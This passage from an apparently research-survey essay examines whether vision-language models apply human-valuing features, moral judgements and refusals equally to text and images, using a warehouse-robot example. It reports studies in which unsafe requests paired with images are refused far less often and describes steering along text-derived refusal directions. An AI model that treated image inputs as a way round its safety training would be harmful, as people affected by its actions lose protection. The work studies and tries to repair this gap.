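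Nikankin and colleagues measured a circuit's success by its faithfulness, which is calculated from the difference between the network's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. If that difference is 5 in the full network, −5 with every component ablated and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.8. They chose the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8.

The text and image circuits for a task shared only about 18% of their components on average. The researchers then swapped parts of the circuits between modalities. The components that process the question and those that produce the answer worked nearly as well in the other modality, even though most of them differed between the two circuits. The components that process the image or text being asked about did no better than random ones.

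Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a network processes two modalities differently, since two sets of components can do the same job. A tester who finds that a thermal image and a photograph activate different components should swap one set for the other before drawing a conclusion. The failed swaps matter more here, because information about a person in an image enters the network through the components that could not be swapped.

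### Recalling facts from a name and from a photograph

Recall of facts about people is a good test case because the language model in a VLM learned most of its facts from text and has to apply them to images. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this, PopVQA, in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. It has 15,395 pictures, of which 63.6% show celebrities and the rest show landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They first asked each model to name the subject of the picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked for facts about each subject in two ways, once by name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with "the subject of this image" in place of the name.

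| Model | All subjects, from the name | All subjects, from the picture | Celebrities, from the name | Celebrities, from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 27.6% | 54.3% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 65.6% | 53.4% | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 47.6% | 43.3% | 54.4% | 41.8% |

The models had recognised all of these subjects, so failed recognition cannot explain the gap. Only 294 of the 925 subjects that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised were celebrities, so its overall figures mostly reflect subjects other than people. Overall figures can understate the gap for people, as they do for Qwen2-VL, whose gap is about 4 points overall but about 12.5 points for celebrities. Qwen2-VL answered questions about paintings better from the picture than from the title, which lowered its overall gap.

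When asked for the subject's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the subject's own name instead, so the person's identity reached the output but the requested fact did not. Pictures sometimes contained clues to the answer, such as a French national team shirt suggesting that the player spoke French, so the true gap in recall may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a test that needs no access to the network's activations. The researchers ask the model whether the picture shows a given person, and repeat the question with three wrong names. If the model says yes to the right name and no to the others, they ask for a fact about the person in the picture. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the name in the question. In 14.4% to 21.0% of all PopVQA cases, depending on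 the model, the answer was wrong without the name and right with it. Some of these corrections could be due to chance, because rewording a question can change a model's answer even when it adds no information. A tester should also reword the question without adding the name and count how many answers that corrects.

### When identity forms too late

In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. They tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each, again keeping only pictures whose subject the model had named. When a VLM was built on a separate language model, they gave that original model the subject's name and compared its performance with the VLM's performance on images. Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse with images than with names.

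The drops in their results are relative. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, fell from 41% to 23%, a drop of 18 percentage points, or 43.9% of the original accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 36.7%, close to the 39% that follows from Cohen and colleagues' figures for the same model. The agreement is useful because the baselines differ. Training on images could have damaged the language model's memory for facts, which would inflate the drop measured against the original model. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by giving the name and the picture to the same VLM.

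Venhoff and colleagues then added noise to the name or the image and estimated which parts of the network mattered for restoring the right answer. In the language models, these were early MLPs at the tokens of the name, which seem to look up facts about the person, and later layers at the last token, which turn those facts into an answer. When three LLaVA models were given an image instead, the later layers still mattered, but the early MLPs apparently contributed little.

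The researchers found a possible explanation by training a classifier at each layer to read the subject's identity from the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, the classifier did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones, by which point the activations had already passed the early MLPs. The test used pictures from 50 ImageNet categories, so the result concerns kinds of things, not individual people.

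The causal test used 100 questions per LLaVA model that the VLM got wrong and its original language model got right. The researchers recorded the output of the language model's early MLPs at the name and copied it into the VLM's early layers. This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same activations to random positions. The difference supports their explanation, but about two thirds of the errors remained. The copied activations also contained the result of the lookup, so the experiment shows that this result was missing but doesn't establish whether having the identity earlier would have been enough to produce it.

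Cohen and colleagues found further evidence of late processing in a patching experiment. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of a picture and, at one layer, replaced the activations of all the image tokens with those from a different picture. When they did this at any layer up to 14, the model named the new subject. From about layer 20 of 32, it mostly named the original subject, because the later tokens had already received its identity. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, the change came at about layers 17 and 24.

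In another experiment, they froze the image tokens from an early layer until layer 20, so that the layers in between could not improve them. One version of LLaVA-MORE could still name almost half of the subjects it normally recognised, and the other over 30%. If late identification fully explained the gap in recall, the gap should be smaller for these subjects. It was slightly larger, at about 18 points in both versions, against 17 and 15 for the other subjects.

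The two sets of results are consistent if an image token can contain identity in a form that the early MLPs cannot use. The MLPs learned from names, and Venhoff and colleagues note that LLaVA's visual tokens are not initially aligned with word tokens. A newly trained probe can therefore find a person in layer 1 even if the components that act on people in text cannot respond until layer 18. This is another reason to test with the direction from the original modality.

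Nikankin and colleagues tried to correct the timing directly with back-patching. They recorded the activations of the image tokens in a late layer, where they resemble text more closely, and ran the model again with these activations inserted into an earlier layer. This closed about 32% of the gap between images and text across their five tasks. For facts about people and landmarks it added only 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, so making the late activations available earlier is evidently not enough for recall. Venhoff and colleagues found that back-patching recovered only 13% of the lost answers in their LLaVA models.

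### Models with a smaller gap

Neither Gemma 3 model that Venhoff and colleagues tested showed the gap. One scored 40% from both names and images, and the other scored 46% from both. In the smaller model, the probe detected identity from the earliest layers, and the early MLPs mattered for images as well as names. Three other natively multimodal models, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, scored three to four points lower from images, a relative drop of about 5%. With 1,000 questions, differences this small could be partly chance.

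A model can also avoid the gap without native training. Qwen2.5-VL has an attached image encoder but had far more multimodal training than LLaVA. Its 7-billion-parameter version dropped only from 30% to 28% and used the early MLPs for images too. Its 72-billion-parameter version did better with images than its language model did with names.

Two modalities can have equal averages and still differ on individual questions. Vo and colleagues also tested the smaller Gemma 3 model, and at least 14.4% of its PopVQA cases failed until the name appeared. They did not count failures in the other direction, and they removed questions that any of their models could answer without the picture. If Gemma 3 gets some facts only from names and the same number only from pictures, its average gap is zero. For a safety test, the cases that fail only in the new modality matter, whatever the average is.

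Reasoning in steps before answering also helps. In tests by Venhoff and colleagues, it raised Pixtral-12B's score on images from 36% to 48%, above that of its language model, which rose from 41% to 45%. GPT-4o reached 79% on both images and text. Reasoning probably helps because the model first writes down the person's name, which then enters at the first layer like any other text. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse because its answers became less orderly. A robot controller that turns each image into a movement without writing anything would not get this benefit.

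Results from November 2026 suggest that recognition is now the larger problem for models that reason. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, on questions about the subjects of pictures. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. Naming the subject corrected 84.9% of those errors, where the models had the relevant facts but were retrieving facts about the wrong subject.

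In *GraphSeer*, from the same month, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two sets, one based on the fact database YAGO and the other on Wikidata. A gap remained when the model could not reason before answering.

| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning switched off | YAGO | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Named the subject of the photograph | 35% | 47% |
| Answered correctly from the photograph | 6% | 11% |
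| Answered correctly from the name | 8% | 14% |

These figures include photographs the model did not recognise, so they mix failed recognition with failed recall and are not comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. Li and colleagues also looked for the answer in the model's activations just before it replied. The signal was weak before layer 48 and peaked at layer 60 of 64. They connect this with identity forming late, but the signal would probably also peak late if the model were given a written name.

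### Changing what a model sees or hears with words

The evidence so far is mostly about failures to use a feature in images, but *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that networks can use shared representations. Its hypothesis, taken from neuroscience, is that a model converts different kinds of input into a common space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. In models trained mainly on English, this space lies close to the representations of English words.

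To test whether the models use this space, Wu and colleagues used words to change activations and checked the effect on other kinds of input. In one experiment, they gave Chameleon, an early-fusion model, an image with two colours. In the tokens for one colour, they replaced the activations with the vector for a third colour's word minus the vector for the original colour's word. They then asked the model which two colours the image showed. They counted the change as successful only if the model named both the new colour and the one they had left alone, which rules out the possibility that it was simply repeating the inserted word for everything. At the best layer, over 80% of the 48 cases succeeded.

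In the experiment with sound, the researchers played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN, a model of audio and text, and asked it whether each animal was a mammal. In layer 13, they subtracted the vector for the correct animal's word and added the vector for another animal's word. The model became less likely to answer "yes" when the new word named a non-mammal in place of a mammal, and more likely when the word named a mammal in place of a non-mammal. The added vector was for an animal, not for "yes" or "no", so the model must have used the changed concept to work out the answer.

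Sentiment also carried over between languages. Adding the difference between Llama 3's activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the tone of what it wrote in Spanish and Chinese, about as effectively as the difference for the corresponding words in those languages. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to valuation, but it changed the tone of the text, not how the model weighed harm to anyone.

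*Through the LENS* (2026) reports similar transfer in LLaVA. Steering image tokens in layer 8 towards a concept found mainly in text worked about as well as steering them towards one found mainly in images. LLaVA's later layers can apparently use a text-like concept at an image token's position. If so, the recall failures may arise because real pictures do not produce such a concept early enough.

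These experiments have the same weakness as steering in the collision example, because they show what happens when someone puts a word's vector into the network, which differs from the activations a photograph produces. When Wu and colleagues examined LLaVA's activations for plain red, green, blue and black images, the right colour word was the closest word in slightly over 20% of cases at the best layer. That is far above chance for a large vocabulary, but most of the activations were closer to some other word. The colours and animals were also simple, and Chameleon failed at harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours, even without any intervention.

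Changes made by training carry over less reliably. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make models forget which name belongs to which person by training them further on wrong names. In models that had learned the names from pictures, retraining on written descriptions mainly impaired recognition from descriptions and only slightly reduced recognition from pictures. So if a developer uses text to correct how a model treats people, the correction may not carry over to images.

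### Recording where the feature appears and where the network uses it

For each modality, a tester should record the first layer at which the human direction separates scenes with people from empty ones. The tester has to measure the image tokens and the later tokens separately, because a person can be detectable in the image tokens well before the information reaches the part of the network that produces the output.

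The tester can then use patching to find which layers depend on the feature. They run the network on a photograph of an empty aisle and, at one layer, copy in the human score from a photograph of the same aisle with a worker. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of the effect on the output. The effect stays at full strength until the patch passes the first component that uses the feature, falls as the patch passes more of them, and disappears after the last.

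Suppose the feature appears in layer 6 for photographs, and the effect of patching starts to fall after layer 10 and is gone after layer 14. If the feature appears in layer 8 for thermal images, every component that depends on it can respond. If it appears in layer 12, it is too late for some of those components, and if it appears in layer 20, it is too late for all of them, even though a test in layer 20 would give an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 for both cameras.

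The network may use a separate feature for people in thermal images, so the tester should also compute a human direction from those images alone and ablate it in the earlier layers. If the output changes, the network is using some other route to the output, and the tester has to find out how reliable that route is.

A feature for people in general may well form earlier than the identity of a particular celebrity. Cohen and colleagues found a hint of this when they blocked information in a picture of Donald Trump from reaching later tokens in LLaVA's early layers. With the first few layers blocked, the model gave his name, and with slightly more blocked, it described a man in a suit at a microphone. But with every layer blocked, it still described a man in a suit and called him "Mike", although no information from the picture could reach the answer. A tester who relied on the model's description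 would have wrongly concluded that it had detected a person.

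## Testing whether valuation follows the feature

Patching can show that a network uses its human feature to describe the people it sees. Showing shared valuation requires more, because the last two links of the argument concern whether the network also uses the feature to count harm to people against a plan. A high cosine between the human directions in two modalities does not guarantee that this use carries over, as can be shown geometrically.

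### What a cosine guarantees about a value score

Suppose valuation is a linear readout. Its score is the dot product of the activations with a fixed vector w, and a higher score makes the system more cautious. Let t be the human direction in text and v the human direction in images, where w, t and v all have length one. The text direction's score is a = w · t, and the cosine between the two human directions is c = t · v. The tester knows a and c and wants to know w · v, the image direction's score.

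To find its limits, write w and v each as a part along t plus a remainder at right angles to t:

w = a t + p and v = c t + q

Because w and v have length one, p has length √(1 − a²) and q has length √(1 − c²). Multiplying out gives w · v = ac + p · q. The dot product of p and q can be positive or negative, but its size cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The image score therefore lies between

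ac − √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)) and ac + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.9, these limits are 0.45 − 0.38 and 0.45 + 0.38, or about 0.07 and 0.83. At the lower limit, a person in an image adds only a seventh as much caution as a person in text, even though the two human directions are closely aligned. With c = 0.49, about the average that Lee and colleagues measured between image and text directions in CLIP, the limits are −0.51 and 1.00. Because the lower limit is now negative, a person in an image could make the system less cautious.

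The sign is certain to stay the same only if a² + c² is greater than 1. For a = 0.5, c has to exceed 0.87. A readout that depends on many things besides people has a smaller a, and for a = 0.1, c has to exceed 0.995.

These limits are worst cases. If p and q pointed in random directions in a layer with 4,096 units, p · q would be close to zero, and with c = 0.49 the image score would usually fall between 0.22 and 0.27. The weight given to people would roughly halve, but its sign would not change. However, training does not choose directions at random. If the human direction in thermal images overlaps with the direction for machinery, and the readout has learned that machinery needs no caution, p · q is negative. A tester with access to w should therefore compute w · v directly instead of relying on the cosine. The limits do not apply to a nonlinear readout.

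A modality gap adds a second problem. Suppose every image adds the same offset o to the activations, whatever it shows. An image with human feature strength f then scores

w · o + f (w · v)

The first term shifts every image's score by the same amount. In the example below, w · v is 0.45 and the robot slows down when the score exceeds 0.25.

| | Text | Image, no offset | Image, offset score −0.4 | Image, offset score +0.4 |
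|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the aisle | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worker in the aisle | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The robot never slows down with the negative offset and always slows down with the positive one, even though a worker raises the score by 0.45 in all three image columns. The offset would not affect a critic that compares two routes on the same image, because it cancels, but it would affect an emergency stop or a refusal, which depends on a threshold.

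### Moral dilemmas in text and in images

A chat model has no known vector w, so the evidence has to come from its choices. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested six VLMs on 84,240 computer-generated dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model can throw two human passengers out of a sinking lifeboat to save a sheep and a fox. In every dilemma, the model has to say whether it will act, answering only yes or no.

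The models faced the dilemmas in three modes. In text mode, they received a written description. In image mode, they received a picture in the style of a simple video game, with the written dilemma printed inside it. In caption mode, they described the picture and transcribed its text, then answered from their own description and transcription. A difference between text and caption mode suggests that the extra detail in the caption affected the answers, while a difference between caption and image mode suggests that the image itself did.

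The first experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost if the model acted, from 1:10 to 10:1. As the ratio rose, LLaMA-3.2-90B's chance of acting rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 in text but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 in images. LLaVA-v1.6-34B almost never acted in text and almost always acted in images, regardless of the ratio.

A second experiment changed one detail at a time, such as whether the model would gain by acting. Yang and colleagues report the effects as changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting. For LLaVA, the effect of personal gain was −0.17 in text, −0.05 in captions and +0.46 in images. If the chance of acting were otherwise 50%, personal gain would lower it to 46% in text and raise it to 61% in images. In text, LLaMA was less likely to act when the action used one person's death as the means of saving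 others (−0.42), but in images this made almost no difference (+0.06).

The same experiment compared different kinds of victim. In text, the models strongly preferred saving humans over animals. They also favoured the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men, and the poor over the rich. In images, nearly all of these preferences fell towards zero, including the preference for humans over animals.

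Some models were more consistent across modes. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained as sensitive to the number of lives in images as in text, and Qwen3-VL-32B changed less between modes than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini was also consistent about personal gain, although it chose it more often than the other models did in every mode. Yang and colleagues single out no model as an exception for the preference for humans over animals.

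A third experiment used only the trolley problem. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices and estimated how much of them each factor explained. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share explained by the characters' race, gender and profession rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, while the share explained by the number of lives fell from about 22% to under 5%. This need not contradict the second experiment, because the characters' share can rise when the number of lives matters less, even if the characters' own influence stays the same or shrinks. All the characters were human, so the experiment cannot show whether a model prefers humans to animals.

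### What the flattened preferences could mean

Yang and colleagues conclude that visual input bypasses the safety training that models received in text. This follows only if the models understood the dilemmas equally well as text and as images. The main check was whether they could transcribe the text in the images. The paper reports a similarity above 95% for all models, but its detailed results include 84% for LLaMA and 67% for GPT-4o-mini on the trolley dilemmas, partly because refusals to transcribe counted as failures. On the dilemmas used to compare humans with animals, all six models exceeded 95%.

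A supplementary analysis of the two Qwen models found that their internal activations clustered roughly by the moral value the answer favoured. Neither check tested whether the models recognised the small pixelated characters. That may not have mattered, since the text in the picture also names them. But the text also means that image mode mainly tests how a model responds to a dilemma it reads in a picture, which is quite different from perceiving a person through a camera.

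A change of format can alter a model's answers even to questions that don't involve values. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same maths and knowledge questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture. They counted only questions that the model had transcribed correctly. The share that received the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for the weakest model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. It was 71.3% for GPT-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues also tested. A model that reasons less reliably about text in images could become less sensitive to the number of lives even if it valued them just as much. To distinguish weaker reasoning from a change in valuation, a tester could ask a factual question about the same pictures, such as whether acting would save the human or the animal.

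Flattened preferences could also come from a tendency to answer yes. If acting saves the human in half of the dilemmas and the animal in the other half, a model that always answers yes saves each equally often, so its measured preference is zero whatever it would otherwise choose. LLaVA's answers to the dilemmas about numbers fit this pattern. However, according to Yang and colleagues' appendix, LLaVA was barely sensitive to the numbers even in text, so it had little sensitivity to lose. Asking half of the questions in reverse, so that yes means leaving things as they are, would reveal such a bias. The bias would still be dangerous in a deployed system, but it would need a different remedy.

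Some preferences are better flattened, since a robot that protects rich and poor or men and women equally in images is better than one that ranks them. The drop that matters for the robot is in the preference for humans over animals, and here the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It gives the strength of this preference in text as about 0.9 in one sentence and as below 0.5 a few lines later. According to the appendix, the figures are log-odds, so 0.9 would turn an even choice into 71% for the human and 0.5 would turn it into 62%. The lower figure may have been meant for images, in which case the preference weakened there but may not have disappeared. Someone should rerun this comparison before relying on it, and *Dataset Card for Moral Dilemma Simulation (MDS)* describes the public dataset needed to do so.

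The result is therefore good evidence that the models' choices about people can change when a dilemma is shown as a picture instead of text, but weaker evidence that the models value people less in pictures. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Other tests of moral judgement in images

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) checks recognition more strictly. The researchers took 224 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and asked six models which of two answers was more typical of a given country. The answers appeared either as text or as a pair of nearly identical pictures. Average accuracy was 72.8% with text and 62.6% with pictures. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model could match both pictures to the written answers, the gap narrowed from 10.2 points to 7.7, so failed recognition explained about a quarter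 of it. The remaining gap was 1.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 10.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results show that a model can identify what is in a picture and still fail to apply what it knows to it. However, the test measures what models know about other people's values, so it does not show what the models themselves value.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether the picture affects models' moral judgements at all. It paired 8,444 images with 21,977 written actions, several for each image, and three people rated how acceptable each action was in the pictured setting. For example, drinking from a bottle that a stranger has opened sounds risky, but the raters judged it neutral when the picture showed an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, then rated the same actions from 1 to 5.

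When two actions for the same image differed by at least one point in the human ratings, the models ordered them correctly 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Equal ratings earned half a point, so a model that gave most actions the same rating would also score close to 50%. A single human rater agreed with the other two 72% of the time. The models' explanations often mentioned the image without relying on it. Even when an explanation seemed to depend on the image, the rating often stayed the same when the researchers removed it.

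In a test of shared valuation, a system that ignores its camera and judges by the written instructions alone will give colour and thermal images the same score, which looks like perfect transfer. The tester therefore has to remove the person from each image and check that the score changes.

Scores can vary for reasons unrelated to modality. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the moral verdicts of 23 VLMs flipped 40.3% of the time on average under changes that did not alter the moral facts. A tester should measure how much a score varies within one modality before attributing a difference to the sensor.

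People's judgements can also depend on modality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one group of people read pairs of AI responses and another group heard them. The groups preferred the same response for 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Noisy ratings probably explain part of the disagreement, but the effect of modality also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. People were rating the quality of responses, not anyone's safety, so the results are not a reason for a robot to protect people less in the dark. However, a reward model trained on ratings of written responses may not match what people would prefer to hear.

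Tests of physical safety are closer to the warehouse case. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents tests for models that control robots and reports a gap between their results on text and on images or video. *ARC* (2026), which proposes safety rules for deployed robots, says the models understand text better than video. But a lower score on video could mean that a model failed to detect the danger or that it detected the danger and gave it too little weight, and these failures need different fixes.

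### Refusals of equivalent requests

Refusals give a second measure of valuation, since many of the requests that models learn to refuse would hurt someone if fulfilled. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 972 unsafe requests, each presented as text alone and as text combined with an image. All six models refused less often when the request included an image.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image |
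|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The combined form might have been harder to understand, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this. Two models compared both forms of each unsafe request and judged that the intent was the same in 97% and 98% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini also examined the four open models' non-refusing responses. Depending on the model, between 83% and 98% of these engaged at least partly with the unsafe purpose. The models had therefore usually understood what the user wanted, though this does not establish that they had recognised it as harmful.

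Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, counted warnings as well as refusals. In a pilot test, the model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text revealed the danger and 53.3% of the time when only the image did. They then read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but did not treat it as dangerous, like the robot that reports a worker in the aisle and does not slow down.

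Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model attends too little to visual signs of danger. In the layers that produce refusals, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text, while image tokens showing something harmful received 3.0% of the attention given to the image. These percentages are hard to compare because an image usually has many more tokens than a short request, and a dangerous object may cover only a few of them.

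Differences in refusal rates can also be too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues present a fall in Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals as evidence that images bypass safety training, but on the dilemmas that varied one detail at a time, the rate fell only from 1.06% in text to 0.51% in images.

### A refusal direction learned from text

To find out whether the machinery behind refusals is shared, researchers compute a refusal direction. They average a model's activations for text requests it refused, subtract the average for requests it accepted, and scale the result to length one. This direction is a measurable stand-in for w. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, applied it to images. They measured how well the direction r separates unsafe images from safe ones by comparing average cosines:

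separation = mean cos(h, r) over unsafe images − mean cos(h, r) over safe images

Here h is the vector of activations for one image. In the three models the researchers examined, the separation was close to zero. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both scored high on the refusal direction. The researchers then estimated what all images have in common by averaging the activations for randomly coloured pictures with no content, and subtracted this average. After this, unsafe images aligned with refused text and safe images with accepted text.

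For example, suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), an unsafe image contributes (1, 0), a safe image contributes (−1, 0), and every image adds an offset of (5, 5). The activations are then (6, 5) and (4, 5), and their cosines with the refusal direction are 0.77 and 0.62, a separation of about 0.14. Subtracting the offset changes the cosines to 1 and −1, a separation of 2. The dot products differ by 2 with or without the offset. The offset makes both vectors longer and turns them toward the same direction, which brings the cosines closer together, but it cannot change the order of the dot products.

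The direction learned from text therefore ranked the images equally well before and after the correction. But the offset obscures where the boundary lies. Both images in the example have a positive score, so a rule that refuses whenever the score is positive would refuse both. Similarly, when D'Incà and colleagues strengthened refusal in proportion to the uncorrected score at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe requests. A tester who uses a direction from another modality should report the area under the ROC curve, which ignores a constant offset, separately from the error rate at the threshold the system uses.

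Zhang and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction causes refusals. They gave each of four open models 50 harmless requests with images and pushed the activations along the direction learned from text. The models refused 68% to 92% of the requests. An equally strong push in the opposite direction led to refusals in at most 8% of cases, and a push at right angles in at most 18%. The later layers evidently still respond to the refusal direction when the input includes an image.

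Unsafe requests with images usually did not get far enough along this direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far they had to push a harmless input before the model refused, then counted the unsafe inputs that passed this threshold without a push. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share that passed fell from 91.6% for text to 42.6% with images. For LLaVA, it fell from 31.9% to zero. They describe the boundary as intact in the multimodal setting, but they had to estimate a separate threshold for each modality, so their results support a shared direction more clearly than a shared threshold.

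The two teams found shifts in opposite directions. In Gemma 3, images in general scored too high on the refusal direction, while in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, unsafe requests with images scored too low. The teams used different models, layers and tasks, and the geometry does not determine the sign of w · o. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a more consistent pattern. In all 15 of its comparisons, adding a harmless image changed the activations in a direction that had a positive cosine with the text refusal direction, with an average of 0.35. At that cosine, only about 12% of the squared length of the change lies along the refusal direction, but if the change is large, this can be enough to move an input across a threshold.

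### Shared structure with different behaviour

These results may mean that models already have value-relevant structure that works across modalities. Directions learned from text separate unsafe images from safe ones and cause refusals when the input contains an image. Xiao and colleagues also report that a direction computed partly from harmful text raised the tendency to refuse dangerous combinations of text and image. At some layers, it raised this tendency much more for dangerous combinations than for harmless ones, so it did not just increase refusal in general.

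The other reading is that safety learned in text does not carry over, because the models behave differently when images are involved. Both readings can be true, since the later layers can respond to a direction in the same way in both modalities while real images produce too little activation along it, or produce it too late, as happened with facts about people. In terms of the four links, pushing activations along the direction shows that refusal depends on it, and the refusal rates without this intervention show that images trigger refusal through it less fully than text does.

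The second reading has to take priority when deciding whether to deploy a system, because people's safety depends on what the system does with real inputs. The first matters for repair. Zhang and colleagues trained the four open models to move unsafe inputs with images past the refusal boundary, which raised their average refusal rate to 99% with less than a 2% loss in general performance. But this training required unsafe examples with images, so it taught the models to refuse in the new modality and did not show that refusal had carried over. The correction by D'Incà and colleagues is closer to transfer because it uses only text requests and coloured pictures.

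All of this shared structure was in the language model. A robot's critic that takes its input directly from an image encoder may not benefit from it. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, argue that CLIP's designers did not build it to represent moral meaning, and they add a term to its training loss to change this. Their labels describe virtues and vices such as care and harm. For an image with labels A and a text with labels B, the target similarity is

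2 × (number of labels in both A and B) / (number of labels in A or B) − 1

If the image has the labels "care" and "fairness" and the text has only "care", the target is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. The new term penalises the squared difference between this target and the similarity of the embeddings. The resulting embeddings capture moral content in images and text better than CLIP's do. But an encoder that recognises harm in both modalities only has a better feature, and another part of the system still has to make that harm a reason against acting.

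### Refusing a request and valuing a person

A refusal alone doesn't show that a model values a person, because models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), for instance, studies models that refuse because they cannot answer from the picture they have. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that a model's tendency to begin its reply with a refusal depends on a single direction, but its controls suggest that this direction is linked to refusing in general rather than to harm specifically. The study had not yet tested recordings of human speech.

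Another difference is that the refusal experiments vary how a request reaches the model, while the warehouse case keeps the request the same and changes the sensor that detects the person. In the experiments, the person who might get hurt often does not appear in the image. A model could refuse a harmful instruction equally often in text and in print and still give no weight to a person's thermal silhouette.

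A refusal may not protect anyone. If a robot is already moving toward a worker, it has to brake or steer, and declining its next task does not help. A robot that refused every task would also have a perfect refusal rate without giving any weight to people. The dilemmas have a related weakness, because they measure whether a system values humans more than animals, and it could value both highly or value neither.

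A more direct measure is how much the robot will give up to keep a person safe. If it accepts a detour of up to 40 seconds to avoid a worker but only 2 seconds to avoid a cardboard box of the same size, it values people more than obstacles. If it accepts only 2 seconds for either one when using the thermal camera, that difference has disappeared, even if the robot still reports every worker correctly and refuses every instruction to hit one.

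## Attaching a new sensor to a trained network

A thermal camera added after training gives a network a kind of input that none of its features were learned from. Philosophers have discussed a human version of this problem since 1688, when William Molyneux asked John Locke whether someone blind from birth, who had learned to tell shapes apart by touch, would recognise them by sight if they suddenly gained it. Molyneux thought not, and Locke agreed, as *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* recounts. According to *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, the question is usually taken to be whether vision and touch share a common spatial structure, since a newly sighted person has had no chance to learn how felt shapes look.

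In 2011, neuroscientists reported a test with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, within 48 hours of an operation on the first eye. The patients examined one shape from a children's toy set and then had to pick it out from two. They were right 98% of the time when they felt all the shapes and 92% when they saw them all. When they felt the first shape and then looked at the two choices, they were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three patients took the test again with new shapes, two of them within a week, and did significantly better with no training between tests.

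Touch and sight each worked well enough for the task, but the patients could not yet connect them. The researchers asked whether the patients would have succeeded at once if they could have seen in three dimensions from the start, and *Investigating what felt shapes look like* disputes the negative answer. The patients could learn from everyday life, but a robot whose weights stay fixed after training cannot. Any connection between its thermal camera and its concept of a person therefore has to exist before it enters the warehouse.

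### Images in a network that learned only from text

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a system close to Molyneux's case. The system connected BEIT, an image encoder that had never processed text, to GPT-J, a language model that had never processed an image. Both models stayed frozen, and only a single matrix between them was trained, on captioned images. The matrix turned each of 196 image patches into a vector that GPT-J could process in place of a word, and GPT-J then wrote a caption.

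If the matrix translated images into language, its output vectors should lie close to the vectors of suitable words. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers looked up the nearest words and scored how well they matched the photograph. These words scored 19.2 on average, the same as words near random vectors, while nouns that people had used to describe the photographs scored 27.9. The translation therefore happens inside GPT-J.

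To find the units involved, the researchers took a noun from each caption and gave every unit a score:

g = z × ∂y/∂z

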